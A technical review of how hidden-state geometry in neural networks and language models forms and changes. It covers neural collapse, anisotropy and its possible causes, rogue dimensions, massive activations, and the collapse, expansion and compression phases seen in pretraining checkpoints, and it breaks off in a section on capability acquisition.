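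Súkeník and colleagues prove that the best possible weights of such a network give approximately collapsed states, and that the approximation improves with depth. In their experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, deeper networks collapsed more. The proof assumes balanced classes and a single correct label for each context, and training may not find the weights it describes. For MLP blocks with two weight matrices, the kind that most transformers have, the result also requires the weight decay to shrink as depth grows. They say that one should not expect collapse in language pretraining, where the same context can have many continuations.

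### What happens in language models

Next-token prediction is also a kind of classification, with one class for every token in the vocabulary. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions for collapse and show how language models break each of them. Their own models learned from TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic stories:

| Condition for collapse | Models trained on TinyStories |
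|---|---|
| At most *d* + 1 classes for states of *d* numbers | 29,233 tokens, with *d* between 64 and 1,024 |
| Equally many examples per class | 16,000 per token on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000 |
| Similar contexts have the same label | Over half of the sequences open with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three quarters of these |
| Training continues past zero error | 1 to 10 passes through the data |

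The first condition is that the hidden states have enough dimensions. Three vectors at 120 degrees to one another fit in a plane, but four vectors at equal angles need three dimensions, and *C* vectors need *C* − 1. A model with 1,024-dimensional hidden states can therefore fit at most 1,025 classes at equal angles.

Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters and found that parts of the pattern developed anyway. In larger and longer-trained models, the states that precede the same token varied less relative to the distance between class means. The class means also spread more evenly over the sphere, and the model's predictions agreed more often with the nearest class mean. The angles between class means did not become equal. Their average cosine fell to about 0.001, but the cosines varied more relative to that average as scale increased, as if the remaining overlap was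 concentrated in certain pairs of tokens. Classifier weights didn't line up better with the class means in larger models either.

The measures that improved with scale were also associated with lower validation loss, but bigger models may simply be better at everything. To check this, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Even spread and agreement with the nearest mean each accounted for about 49% of the variation in validation loss, and alignment with the classifier accounted for 32%. These three results remain significant after correcting for testing seven measures at once, but the link with within-class variability (19%) doesn't. This is better evidence than a comparison across sizes, though a favourable data order could improve the loss and the geometry independently. The models also had only two layers and were trained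 for one pass through the data.

Abrahao argues that the model needs the remaining variation. Suppose the next word is either "he" or "she", and the context makes "he" 90% likely in half of the cases and 10% likely in the other half. The score for "he" minus the score for "she" is the inner product of the hidden state with *u*, the difference between the two words' unembedding rows. This inner product must be about +2.2 when "he" is 90% likely and −2.2 when it is 10% likely. If the states were fully collapsed, it would be the same in every case, so the model could not give different probabilities in different contexts.

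For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves a lower bound:

variance of the score difference ≥ 16 *q̄*(1 − *q̄*) *I*

Here *q̄* is the average probability of one of the tokens, and *I* is the information that the context gives about the choice, in nats. In the example, *q̄* is 0.5 and *I* is 0.37, so the bound is 1.5. The actual variance is 4.8. The proof doesn't depend on balanced classes or long training. The bound rules out full collapse wherever context matters, but it is loose. Across 286 pairs of tokens in four trained models, the median variance was 21 times the bound.

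Measurements of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families fit the idea only in part. Abrahao grouped the states in the second-to-last layer by the token that came next, and sorted the tokens into ten categories. Differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79–91% of the variance in all models but one. Differences between tokens of the same category made up 4–13%, and were larger in categories where the context gave more information about which token came next. Information estimates from one model also predicted these differences in another, so a measurement artefact is unlikely. But the total variance within a category didn't follow the information at all. The measurements therefore support the idea well for the small differences between tokens, but much less for the larger differences between contexts, which keep the states from collapsing.

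### Meaningful clusters before collapse

Full collapse would also erase similarities in meaning, since every class ends up equally far from every other. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested when this happens by training small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest language, an input such as "dark red, small circle" has the label RED_CIRCLE, and the label doesn't indicate that red circles have anything in common with red squares. Early in training, the inner product between two inputs' hidden states still reflected how many attributes the inputs shared, almost perfectly in some models. By 10,000 passes through the 800 examples, this pattern had weakened, and the larger models had moved towards equal separation.

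If language models are in the early part of such a process, their meaningful angles could be a passing stage, though Abrahao's measurements suggest a less simple course. In Pythia, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and fell to about 6%. It then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. OLMo-2 1B showed a similar fall and partial recovery, in a test whose criteria Abrahao had fixed beforehand. In the artificial languages, unlike in real pretraining, each context has only one correct continuation and the model sees it thousands of times, which could explain the disagreement.

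### How the directions of one concept align

Besides the directions of classes, researchers often look for a single direction that stands for a concept such as gender. They expect the step from "man" to "woman" to be parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives an exact solution for how such directions align during training in a very simple network.

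Their data have two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The mean hidden state of each of the four classes is then a sum of four parts: a constant, a shape vector *a* that changes sign with shape, a colour vector that changes sign with colour, and an interaction vector *b* that changes sign with the product of the two. The step from circle to square is 2(*a* + *b*) among red objects and 2(*a* − *b*) among blue ones. If *a* and *b* are perpendicular, the cosine between the two steps is

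α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = ‖*b*‖²/‖*a*‖²

With no interaction, the steps are parallel. When *b* is half as long as *a*, ν is 1/4 and α is 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees.

This cosine, α, affects how well a linear probe transfers to new objects. Suppose someone trains a probe to tell squares from circles using only red objects, then tests it on blue ones. If its error rate on the blue objects would be 2.3% at α = 1, Yang and colleagues' approximation gives 16% at α = 0.5 and 50%, or chance, at α = 0, provided nothing else about the blue objects changes.

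The network has two layers and no nonlinearity, and training minimises squared error. Each part of the hidden state grows separately. If λ is the squared strength of one part, in suitable units, its growth rate is proportional to

λ · (strength in the inputs) · (strength in the targets) / (1 + λ)²

While λ is small, growth is exponential, and the part with the stronger signal grows faster. Once λ is large, growth slows and the weaker part catches up. The ratio ν in the hidden states ends at √(ν_x ν_y), where ν_x and ν_y are the same ratios in the inputs and the targets. If either ν_x or ν_y is zero, the directions become parallel.

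The size of the initial weights changes the path to this end point but not the end point itself. Take ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 1/4, with shape and interaction equally strong at the start, so that α begins at 0 and ends at 1/3. If both parts start at λ = 0.1, the exact solution has α rise to about 0.65 before it falls back. If they start at 0.0001, α reaches 0.996, and it stays near its peak for longer when the starting value is smaller. Someone who stopped training near the peak could easily mistake the almost parallel directions for the final state.

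Adding layers moves the final angle closer to that of the targets. In the same example, the final α in the last hidden layer is 0.33 with one hidden layer, 0.50 with four and 0.55 with nine, approaching the targets' value of 0.6. Within one network, α is also closer to the targets' value in deeper layers than in earlier ones.

For nonlinear networks, Yang and colleagues assume two layers of infinite width. With erf, a smooth S-shaped function, the results stay close to those for linear networks. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the inputs matter more and the targets less. Targets with no interaction no longer guarantee parallel directions if the inputs have a strong interaction. With either function, the nonlinearity never makes the directions better aligned.

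Small convolutional networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes agreed with the predictions about depth and initial scale. The test in large models was narrower. Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinearity from the MLP block just before the point of measurement in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model. Alignment improved for all 18 concepts they tested, each a translation between two languages (such as "man" to "hombre"). Probe accuracy on new cases improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. A similar change to the image model DINOv3 improved or preserved alignment in every layer.

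These interventions support the claim about nonlinearities, even though both models use GELU, which the proof doesn't cover. They don't test the predictions about training, because nobody retrained the models. A large transformer also violates almost every assumption behind the exact solution. It has attention and many overlapping concepts, and its loss is not squared error. The solution also requires the last layer to always be optimal for the current hidden states, which is not the case in a large transformer.

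### Lazy and rich learning

The effect of initial scale is an example of the more general distinction between lazy and rich learning. In lazy learning, the network fits its task while its hidden states stay close to their initial values. In rich learning, also called feature learning, training changes the hidden states substantially.

A network with two weights, *u* and *v*, can fit a target exactly with either a small or a large relative change in its weights, depending on their starting size. Let its output be *uv* minus the starting value of *uv*, so that it begins at 0, and let the target be 1. If both weights start at 10, they grow to about 10.05, a change of 0.5%. If they start at 0.1, they grow to about 1.005, ten times their initial size.

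In the lazy limit, the neural tangent kernel stays constant, so the initial features determine how learning on one example carries over to others. For infinitely wide networks, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that initial scale, learning rate and width determine whether learning is lazy or rich. A network can also switch regimes. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) cites work that explains grokking, where a network generalises long after fitting its training data, as a late switch from lazy to rich learning.

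It is tempting to read the regime off the same-token cosine before and after training. A value near 1 is what lazy learning would produce, but a low value isn't proof of rich learning, since it could come from a rotation of all the states. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, propose a measure tied to the task instead. They treat the hidden states of each class as a cloud and ask how few random dimensions are enough to keep the clouds linearly separable. The number of classes divided by that number of dimensions is the manifold capacity. It is approximately

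capacity ≈ (1 + 1/*R*²)/*D*

where *R* is the radius of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and *D* is their effective dimension.

Chou and colleagues used a scale factor to set the degree of rich learning. In two-layer networks on synthetic data, capacity reflected this setting better than accuracy, the change in the weights or the match between kernel and labels. They also proved, for a two-layer network after one gradient step, that a larger learning rate gives higher capacity and that higher capacity goes with higher accuracy. In these settings, geometry can therefore distinguish lazy from rich learning, but this requires more than one angle. In an image network, the overlap between class centres rose and then fell, while accuracy had already levelled off, so a single measurement of that overlap could come from either stage.

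Looking only at final states can also be misleading. Recurrent networks with different starting weights reached about the same capacity, some from a low initial value and some from a high one. Their final geometry differed too, which is possible because the formula gives the same capacity for different combinations of radius and dimension. For example, a radius of 1 with dimension 4 gives a capacity of 0.5, and so does a radius of 0.5 with dimension 10.

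More reshaping can also make hidden states less useful for other tasks. When Chou and colleagues trained networks on ten image classes far into the rich regime, accuracy on those classes held up, but a linear probe on the same hidden states became much worse at recognising a hundred other classes. They leave transformers to future work, and it isn't obvious which clouds to use for a language model, because the same state may have to support many different continuations.

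In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, Krishnagopal (2026) tracked the covariance of the hidden states through training and divided the length of its path by the straight-line distance between the endpoints. Among networks that learned tasks of the same complexity, this ratio predicted how far the states would drift in further training, while the straight-line distance did not. The networks were small and trained from scratch, so whether this holds for fine-tuning a language model is unknown.

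Fine-tuning starts from weights that pretraining has already shaped, which complicates the idea of laziness. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear network in which every input feature has its own hidden weight and output weight. Pretraining can enlarge the hidden weights of the features it uses. Fine-tuning can then reuse these features easily, but it also needs to change them less, so there is a trade-off between reuse and further feature learning. Anguita and colleagues find an intermediate regime that allows both. Initialising the earlier layer at a smaller scale before pretraining helps the network reach this regime.

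If this carries over to language models, a small change in angle during fine-tuning could mean that pretraining had already supplied the right features, rather than that the model learned little. Anguita and colleagues found that the same initial settings affected image networks and transformers trained on modular arithmetic. However, their exact theory assumes that the output weights are reset before fine-tuning and that training continues to zero error. Fine-tuning a language model normally keeps the pretrained unembedding matrix and stops much earlier.

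## Measurements of trained models: why hidden states point in similar directions

Neural collapse theory describes angles after the average of the class means has been subtracted. In trained language models, a similar average often makes up most of every hidden state, so the hidden states of even unrelated tokens point in similar directions.

### Average cosines in early and current models

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found this pattern in three early language models: ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine between the hidden states of random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer.

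If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two occurrences of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words typically are. After Ethayarajh subtracted this baseline, he found that in GPT-2, words from the same sentence were no more similar than random words, so their high cosines came from anisotropy alone.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 21 newer models on sentences in ten languages. For six of these models, the table gives the average cosine and the number of directions needed to account for 98% of the variance, both at a layer where the languages overlap strongly.

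| Model | Average cosine | Directions for 98% of the variance | Length of a hidden state (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 1,024 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 4,096 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 2,048 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 4,096 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 2,048 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but one spreads its variance over thousands of directions and the other over at most two, the lowest count the procedure can give. After fine-tuning on English examples only, Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 on tasks in other languages and OPT-6.7B scored 0.41. A model can therefore work well despite a high average cosine, but the comparison doesn't show that anisotropy helps, because Qwen3 had far more multilingual training data.

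The pattern across layers has changed since GPT-2. In four of the five families, the average cosine rises quickly after the input, stays high through the middle layers and drops sharply in the last two.

### The arithmetic of a shared component

A simple calculation links these averages to the mean hidden state. Write each state as *h* = *m* + *r*, where *m* is the mean over all tokens and *r* is the part specific to one token. The *r* parts average to zero, so two randomly drawn states have an average inner product of ‖*m*‖². If all states have roughly the same length, dividing by that length squared gives

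average cosine ≈ ‖*m*‖² / ‖*h*‖² = *s*

where *s* is the mean vector's share of the squared length. An average of 0.6, as in GPT-2's middle layers, means that the shared component holds about 60% of it. Subtracting *m* from every state brings the average inner product to zero, and the average cosine with it.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports the average cosine between states for three models of program code, along with the length of the mean state divided by the average length of the states. The square of this ratio should be close to the average cosine. In CodeLlama, the ratio ranges from 0.85 to 0.99 across layers, which predicts cosines from 0.72 to 0.98, and the measured cosines range from 0.74 to 0.97. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the predicted cosines range from 0.85 to 0.94 and the measured ones from 0.84 to 0.95.

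A large shared component pushes the cosines between hidden states into a narrow range near 1. Suppose that two tokens' hidden states have a cosine of *c* after the mean *m* is subtracted, and that the remainders are equally long and perpendicular to *m*. Their raw cosine is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, where *s* is the mean's share of each state's squared length. With *s* = 0.99, a closely related pair with *c* = 0.5 has a raw cosine of 0.995, and a pair with *c* = −0.5 has 0.985. Every possible pair falls between 0.98 and 1.

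The same compression affects comparisons before and after fine-tuning. If training left *m* unchanged but replaced every token's specific part with an unrelated one, the same-token cosine in such a model would still be 0.99. A value near 1 is therefore weak evidence of stability if the hidden states still include the shared component.

Averaging over tokens makes the shared component look larger still, because the specific parts partly cancel. If the specific parts of *n* tokens are unrelated, the share in their average is

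*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

For *s* = 0.2 and 20 tokens, the formula gives 0.83. Published values differ by about as much as these two cosines. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, took the last token's state from each of 10,000 prompts and found average cosines of around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) instead averages the states of all tokens in a question. It reports cosines between unrelated questions from 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 0.88 in Llama-3.1-70B. Averaging could account for much of the gap between 0.2 and 0.88 in the two Llama models, although they also differ in size. The formula overstates the effect of averaging here because tokens within one question are related.

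### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

The shared direction often lies almost exactly along a few coordinate axes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one contribution per coordinate:

cos θ = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, one of the 768 coordinates supplied 76% of the average cosine, and the top three together supplied 97%. In layer 11 of XLNet, another early transformer, a single coordinate supplied more than 99%. They call these coordinates rogue dimensions.

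Normalisation has a learned factor for each coordinate of the residual stream, and Adam scales each weight's update separately. Both distinguish the coordinate axes from other directions, so either could cause the hidden states' common direction to line up with an axis. If nothing distinguished the axes, the common direction would be no more likely to line up with one of them than with any other direction.

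A coordinate with a large constant value raises all cosines without changing their order, but one whose value varies strongly also changes which tokens look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting the coordinates that contributed most and recomputing the cosines. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines recomputed without the top coordinate explained only 5% of the variation in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, the recomputed cosines explained 82% without one coordinate and 23% without three.

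They then set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine did not change the predictions most. Standardising each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) made cosines agree better with human judgements of word similarity.

Current models have even more extreme values. A massive activation is a single number in a hidden state that can be tens of thousands of times larger than the others. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, coordinate 334 has an average value over layers of 2,048 at the marker that opens one biology prompt, 324 at the first word and 147 at the word "biology" (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026, *Embracing Anisotropy*).

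Roh and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on a single coordinate. For each of 57 exam subjects, they looked for the coordinate whose removal lowered accuracy most. Setting it to zero in every layer cut Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 73% to 22%. Choosing the worst of thousands of coordinates on 50 questions per subject exaggerates the effect, but chance alone could hardly produce a drop of 51 points. These coordinates were usually among the 100 with the largest average values.

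Attention may explain why this result looks so different from Timkey and van Schijndel's. The weights in an attention head must add up to 1, even when no token is useful to it. Many heads put most of this unneeded weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Sun and colleagues (2024), who described massive activations, found that attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. Removing a coordinate with massive activations at every layer would disturb attention throughout the network, while removing it near the end leaves most of the computation intact. The two studies also used different models, so this is only a plausible explanation.

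Subtracting the mean can make ordinary states point in more similar directions when a few states have massive activations, because the arithmetic above assumed states of similar length. Suppose 97% of the states have length 100 and point in unrelated directions, while 3% have length 10,000 and all point along one axis. The mean then has length 300, almost entirely because of the 3%. Subtracting it adds the same component of length 300 to every ordinary state, which raises the cosine between them from 0 to 0.9. Scaling every state to length 1 before taking the mean, or leaving out the first token, avoids this problem.

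Directions with high variance can also carry little information. Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which of ten languages a token came from. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a probe on the two dominant directions did no better than chance, while a probe on all the remaining directions was 96–99% accurate. A few extreme states would be enough to create two such dominant directions.

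### Rare tokens, Adam and the output embeddings

Explanations of anisotropy concern two sets of vectors, output embeddings and hidden states. Output embeddings are the rows of the unembedding matrix, one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. Hidden states depend on the context as well as the token. A common direction in one set doesn't imply a common direction in the other.

Gao and colleagues (2019) traced anisotropic output embeddings to rare tokens. Each training step moves the correct token's embedding towards the current hidden state and all other embeddings away from it, in proportion to their predicted probabilities. A rare token is hardly ever the correct one, so nearly all of its updates push it away from the hidden states. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, point out that all embeddings except the correct token's move in the same direction at each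 step. They argue that this shared movement makes the embeddings drift together, and that they don't occupy a narrow cone.

*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) provides the best evidence that rare tokens help cause embeddings to point in similar directions. It reports that freezing the embeddings of rare tokens during training reduced the problem for all tokens, including frequent ones.

Under plain gradient descent, however, the pushes would cancel and the mean embedding would stay where it is, because the error signals *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, add up to zero over the vocabulary. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, attribute the mean's movement to the optimiser. Adam divides each token's update by a number based on that token's average squared gradient (the second moment), which is smaller for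 rare tokens, so the updates no longer add up to zero.

A vocabulary of ten tokens is enough to show the effect. Suppose one token makes up 91% of the text and the other nine make up 1% each, and the untrained model gives each token a probability of 0.1. For simplicity, every hidden state is the single number 1, and the learning rate is also 1.

| | Frequent token | Each rare token | Sum over all ten |
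|---|---|---|---|
| Average update, plain gradient descent | +0.81 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Adam's divisor | 0.86 | 0.13 | |
| Average update, Adam | +0.94 | −0.67 | −5.1 |

With Adam, the mean embedding moves by −0.51, away from the hidden states. Rare tokens supply most of the pushes, and Adam stops the pushes from cancelling, so the two explanations are compatible. As a remedy, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose Coupled Adam, which uses the average second moment of the whole vocabulary for every token. All updates then have the same divisor, so they sum to zero again.

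Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, remove the shift directly by subtracting the mean embedding *μ* from every output embedding after each training step. This greatly changes the angles between these embeddings but leaves the model's predictions, loss and gradients the same, because every token's score falls by the same amount, *μ* · *h*, and softmax depends only on differences between scores.

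Larger scores are more prone to rounding errors, which can make training diverge. Suppose one token has a score of 128.5 and ten others have 128. The first token has a probability of 0.142, but if the computer rounds its score to 128, the probability falls to 0.091. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models with 221 million parameters and separate input and output embeddings at seven learning rates, and averaged how far the final loss was above the best result. The average was 0.41 without any remedy, 0.11 with z-loss (a common penalty on large scores) and 0.06 with centring.

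The cancellation also limits how much the Adam explanation covers. The gradient that reaches a hidden state from the output is Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is token *i*'s output embedding. If all the *e*ᵢ contain the same vector *μ*, its contributions add up to zero, so a shift shared by all output embeddings does not change this gradient. The shift can still affect hidden states in models such as GPT-2, which use one matrix for both input and output embeddings. In other models, anisotropic hidden states need another explanation, which could be Adam's effect on other weights.

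### Self-attention as a cause

Godey and colleagues argue that self-attention explains why hidden states point in similar directions. They measured models that read and predict single characters or bytes, which should be less affected by rare tokens, and also found high average cosines, in some cases higher than in ordinary models. Byte vocabularies can have rare entries too, but rare entries are a less likely explanation for speech models such as Whisper, where the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the convolutional image networks, which have no attention, were close to isotropic.

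Godey and colleagues also added the same vector to every token in random sequences and passed them through an untrained BERT block. The cosines between output states were slightly higher than those between input states, whatever the length of the added vector. Longer added vectors made attention sharper, with more weight on fewer tokens. In checkpoints of BERT models, the average query and the average key moved in parallel or opposite directions during training while attention sharpened. (The inner product of a query and a key gives an attention score.) Godey and colleagues conclude that training favours sharp attention, and that this pushes the vectors in a common direction.

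Part of this mechanism doesn't hold up. For a query *q* and keys *k*ⱼ with mean *k̄*, each score is

*q* · *k*ⱼ = *q* · *k̄* + *q* · (*k*ⱼ − *k̄*)

The first term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. Aligning the average query with the average key therefore doesn't sharpen attention, but lengthening the average query can, because that magnifies the second term.

Results from the untrained BERT block may also not apply well to current models, which normalise the state before attention. If the added vector is very long, it takes up nearly all of the normalised length and shrinks the differences between tokens. With untrained weights, this would make attention flatter.

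Other architectures show that self-attention is neither sufficient nor necessary for a model's internal vectors to point in similar directions. The hidden states of MiT, an image transformer, were nearly isotropic in Godey and colleagues' own comparison. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) studied Mamba-130M, a language model that updates a running memory and has no self-attention. Its memory vectors had average cosines above 0.999 across unrelated sentences. These vectors are not the same as a transformer's hidden states, but attention cannot have aligned them.

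Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, go further and describe the large Pythia models as isotropic. This seems to conflict with Schulte and Rügamer's 0.8 for Pythia-6.9B, and with the 0.61 that Tomihari found between final hidden states in Pythia-2.8B. A difference in layers, tokens or measures could explain the conflict. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) shows that a variant of the popular measure IsoScore depends only on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. This variant measures how unevenly the states spread, but not in which directions, and it ignores their mean. A model like OPT-6.7B could therefore look fairly isotropic by this measure and extremely anisotropic by its average cosine. The Pythia models are weak evidence for either side until someone applies both measures to the same hidden states.

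### The limits of measuring a finished model

Holmström and colleagues' 21 models come from only five families, which differ in training data, tokeniser and architecture. Comparing the families therefore cannot isolate one cause, however many models are included. Comparing models of different sizes within a family removes some of these differences, but larger models also tend to be better at most tasks.

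Measuring one trained model also doesn't show when in training the pattern arose. In BLOOM-560M, 20 directions account for 98% of the variance at the layer in the table. In BLOOMZ-560M, which is the same model after instruction tuning, two directions are enough at the corresponding layer. Someone who had only BLOOMZ-560M could not tell whether pretraining or instruction tuning had concentrated the variance. A high cosine may not come from learning at all, since the outputs of Godey and colleagues' untrained block also had higher cosines than its inputs.

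Rare tokens, the optimiser and attention can all produce vectors with a large common component, so researchers cannot identify the cause from its size alone. They can test a possible cause by changing one factor and training again, as in the experiment with frozen rare tokens, and can test the effects of anisotropy by penalising it during training. They can also measure the geometry at a series of checkpoints, which at least shows when each change occurred.

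## Checkpoint series: how the geometry changes during pretraining

*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) measured several decoders, the models that predict the next token, at a series of checkpoints from their training. Anisotropy grew and then levelled off. The intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate a state among its neighbours, rose sharply at first and fell later.

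### Three phases

Li and colleagues followed the effective rank and the spectral decay exponent through the pretraining of two families: Pythia, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-2, with 1 and 7 billion. At every checkpoint they used the last-token states of the same 15,000 web texts, each at most 512 tokens long. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went down, up and down again:

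- **Collapse** ("warmup"). While the learning rate was still ramping up, the states contracted onto a few directions. Text from this period is repetitive. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B continued one prompt with "The sky was a dark, dark, dark" and kept repeating the word.
- **Expansion** ("entropy-seeking"). The effective rank grew two- to threefold.
- **Compression** ("compression-seeking"). Variance concentrated in the strongest directions again, and the effective rank fell. OLMo-2 7B may have started a second round of expansion and compression late in its training.

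The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers and held for other datasets, text lengths and numbers of texts. But the Pythia models were all trained on the same data in the same order with the same settings, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than their agreement with OLMo-2, which was trained on different data. Li and colleagues used published models, so they could not repeat the training runs with other random seeds.

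These phases describe how the states spread around their mean, because the covariance matrix leaves the mean out. So a falling effective rank doesn't imply a rising average cosine, and the average cosine could have risen in every phase.

### What the models learned in each phase

Li and colleagues measured how closely Pythia reproduced short phrases from its training data by comparing it with an ∞-gram model. This model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data and counts which tokens follow it there. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this run was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models give to the answers.

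The memorisation score rose during expansion, peaked towards the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science exam, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time memorisation levelled off, so most of the improvement came during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn short-range statistics during expansion and learn to use longer contexts during compression.

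The timing fits this account but also others. Trivia answers depend on facts that may appear rarely in the training data, and a model would probably learn such facts later than common phrases regardless of how its geometry changed.

Over whole training runs, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank ranged from −0.62 to −0.89, depending on the model. Accuracy also improved during expansion, when the rank was rising, so the correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase and does not show that a lower rank makes a better model. The p-values, all below 0.003, are hard to interpret because neighbouring checkpoints of one run are not independent. Kulkarni and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and performance across 108 separately trained models.

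Li and colleagues also tested which directions SciQ depends on. They either removed the directions with the most variance from the hidden states or kept only those:

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
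| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Keeping only ten directions removes far more of the state than removing ten does, so the comparison is uneven. Even so, if the strongest directions carried what the model gained during compression, removing 50 of them should have lowered accuracy, and it didn't. This agrees with Holmström and colleagues' finding that a probe on the two dominant directions of Qwen3-8B could not identify a token's language. The new ability could still lie in weaker directions, which may also gain variance during compression.

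Li and colleagues, who go on to apply the same measures to fine-tuning, describe their findings as primarily correlational.

### A toy model with the same phases

They also looked for a mechanism in a model small enough to analyse. Its hidden states are a linear function of the inputs, and a matrix *W* turns them into scores, followed by softmax and the usual loss. The inputs are perpendicular to one another, so adjusting the hidden state of one input doesn't change the hidden states of the others.

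Let *F* hold the hidden states, one per row, and let *W* have one column per token. The matrix *A* holds the prediction errors, *p* − *e*_y, one row per example. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, the two matrices change at the rates

d*F*/d*t* = −η *A* *W*ᵀ and d*W*/d*t* = −η *F*ᵀ*A*

Each matrix appears in the other's update, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. If *F*ᵀ*F* = *WW*ᵀ at the start, this stays true, and both matrices have the same singular values σᵢ. These then follow

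dσᵢ/d*t* = η *g*ᵢ σᵢ

where *g*ᵢ measures how strongly the remaining errors push along direction *i*. Frequent tokens cause most of the error at first, so the model learns them first.

A direction that is already strong also grows faster in absolute terms. Li and colleagues use this to explain compression, but it isn't enough by itself. If *g*ᵢ were the same for all directions, singular values of 2 and 1 would grow to 4 and 2 in the same time. Their shares, and therefore the effective rank, would not change. For the effective rank to fall, the strongest direction must also have a larger *g*ᵢ than the others.

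In the simulation, the hidden states of frequent tokens seem to have separated first. The states then spread out as predictions for these tokens became more confident. Rare tokens began to separate later, and because no unused dimensions were left, they seem to have shared the existing ones. After about 200 steps, the largest singular value grew faster than the second largest, and the effective rank then fell.

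Compression disappeared when all tokens were equally frequent, when squared error replaced the usual loss, or when four tokens shared three dimensions. The last variant had no shortage of dimensions, because three are just enough to place four vectors at equal angles, as in neural collapse. In all three variants, the effective rank rose and didn't come back down.

Language models have very uneven token frequencies and far more tokens than dimensions, so the mechanism could apply to them. The equations contain no learning-rate schedule, so expansion followed by compression can happen without one. But Li and colleagues ran these controls only in the toy model. A more direct test would be to train a small transformer on text with evened-out token frequencies and see whether its representations still compress.

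### Whether the rank falls before a skill appears

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, asked whether the geometry changes before the model's abilities do. This is hard to test in pretraining, because nobody knows exactly when a language model acquires a skill. Billa therefore trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks (copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), each at three levels of difficulty. A skill counts as acquired at the first of three consecutive checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy. By this definition, the models acquired the skill in 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and model size, after 100 to 56,000 steps.

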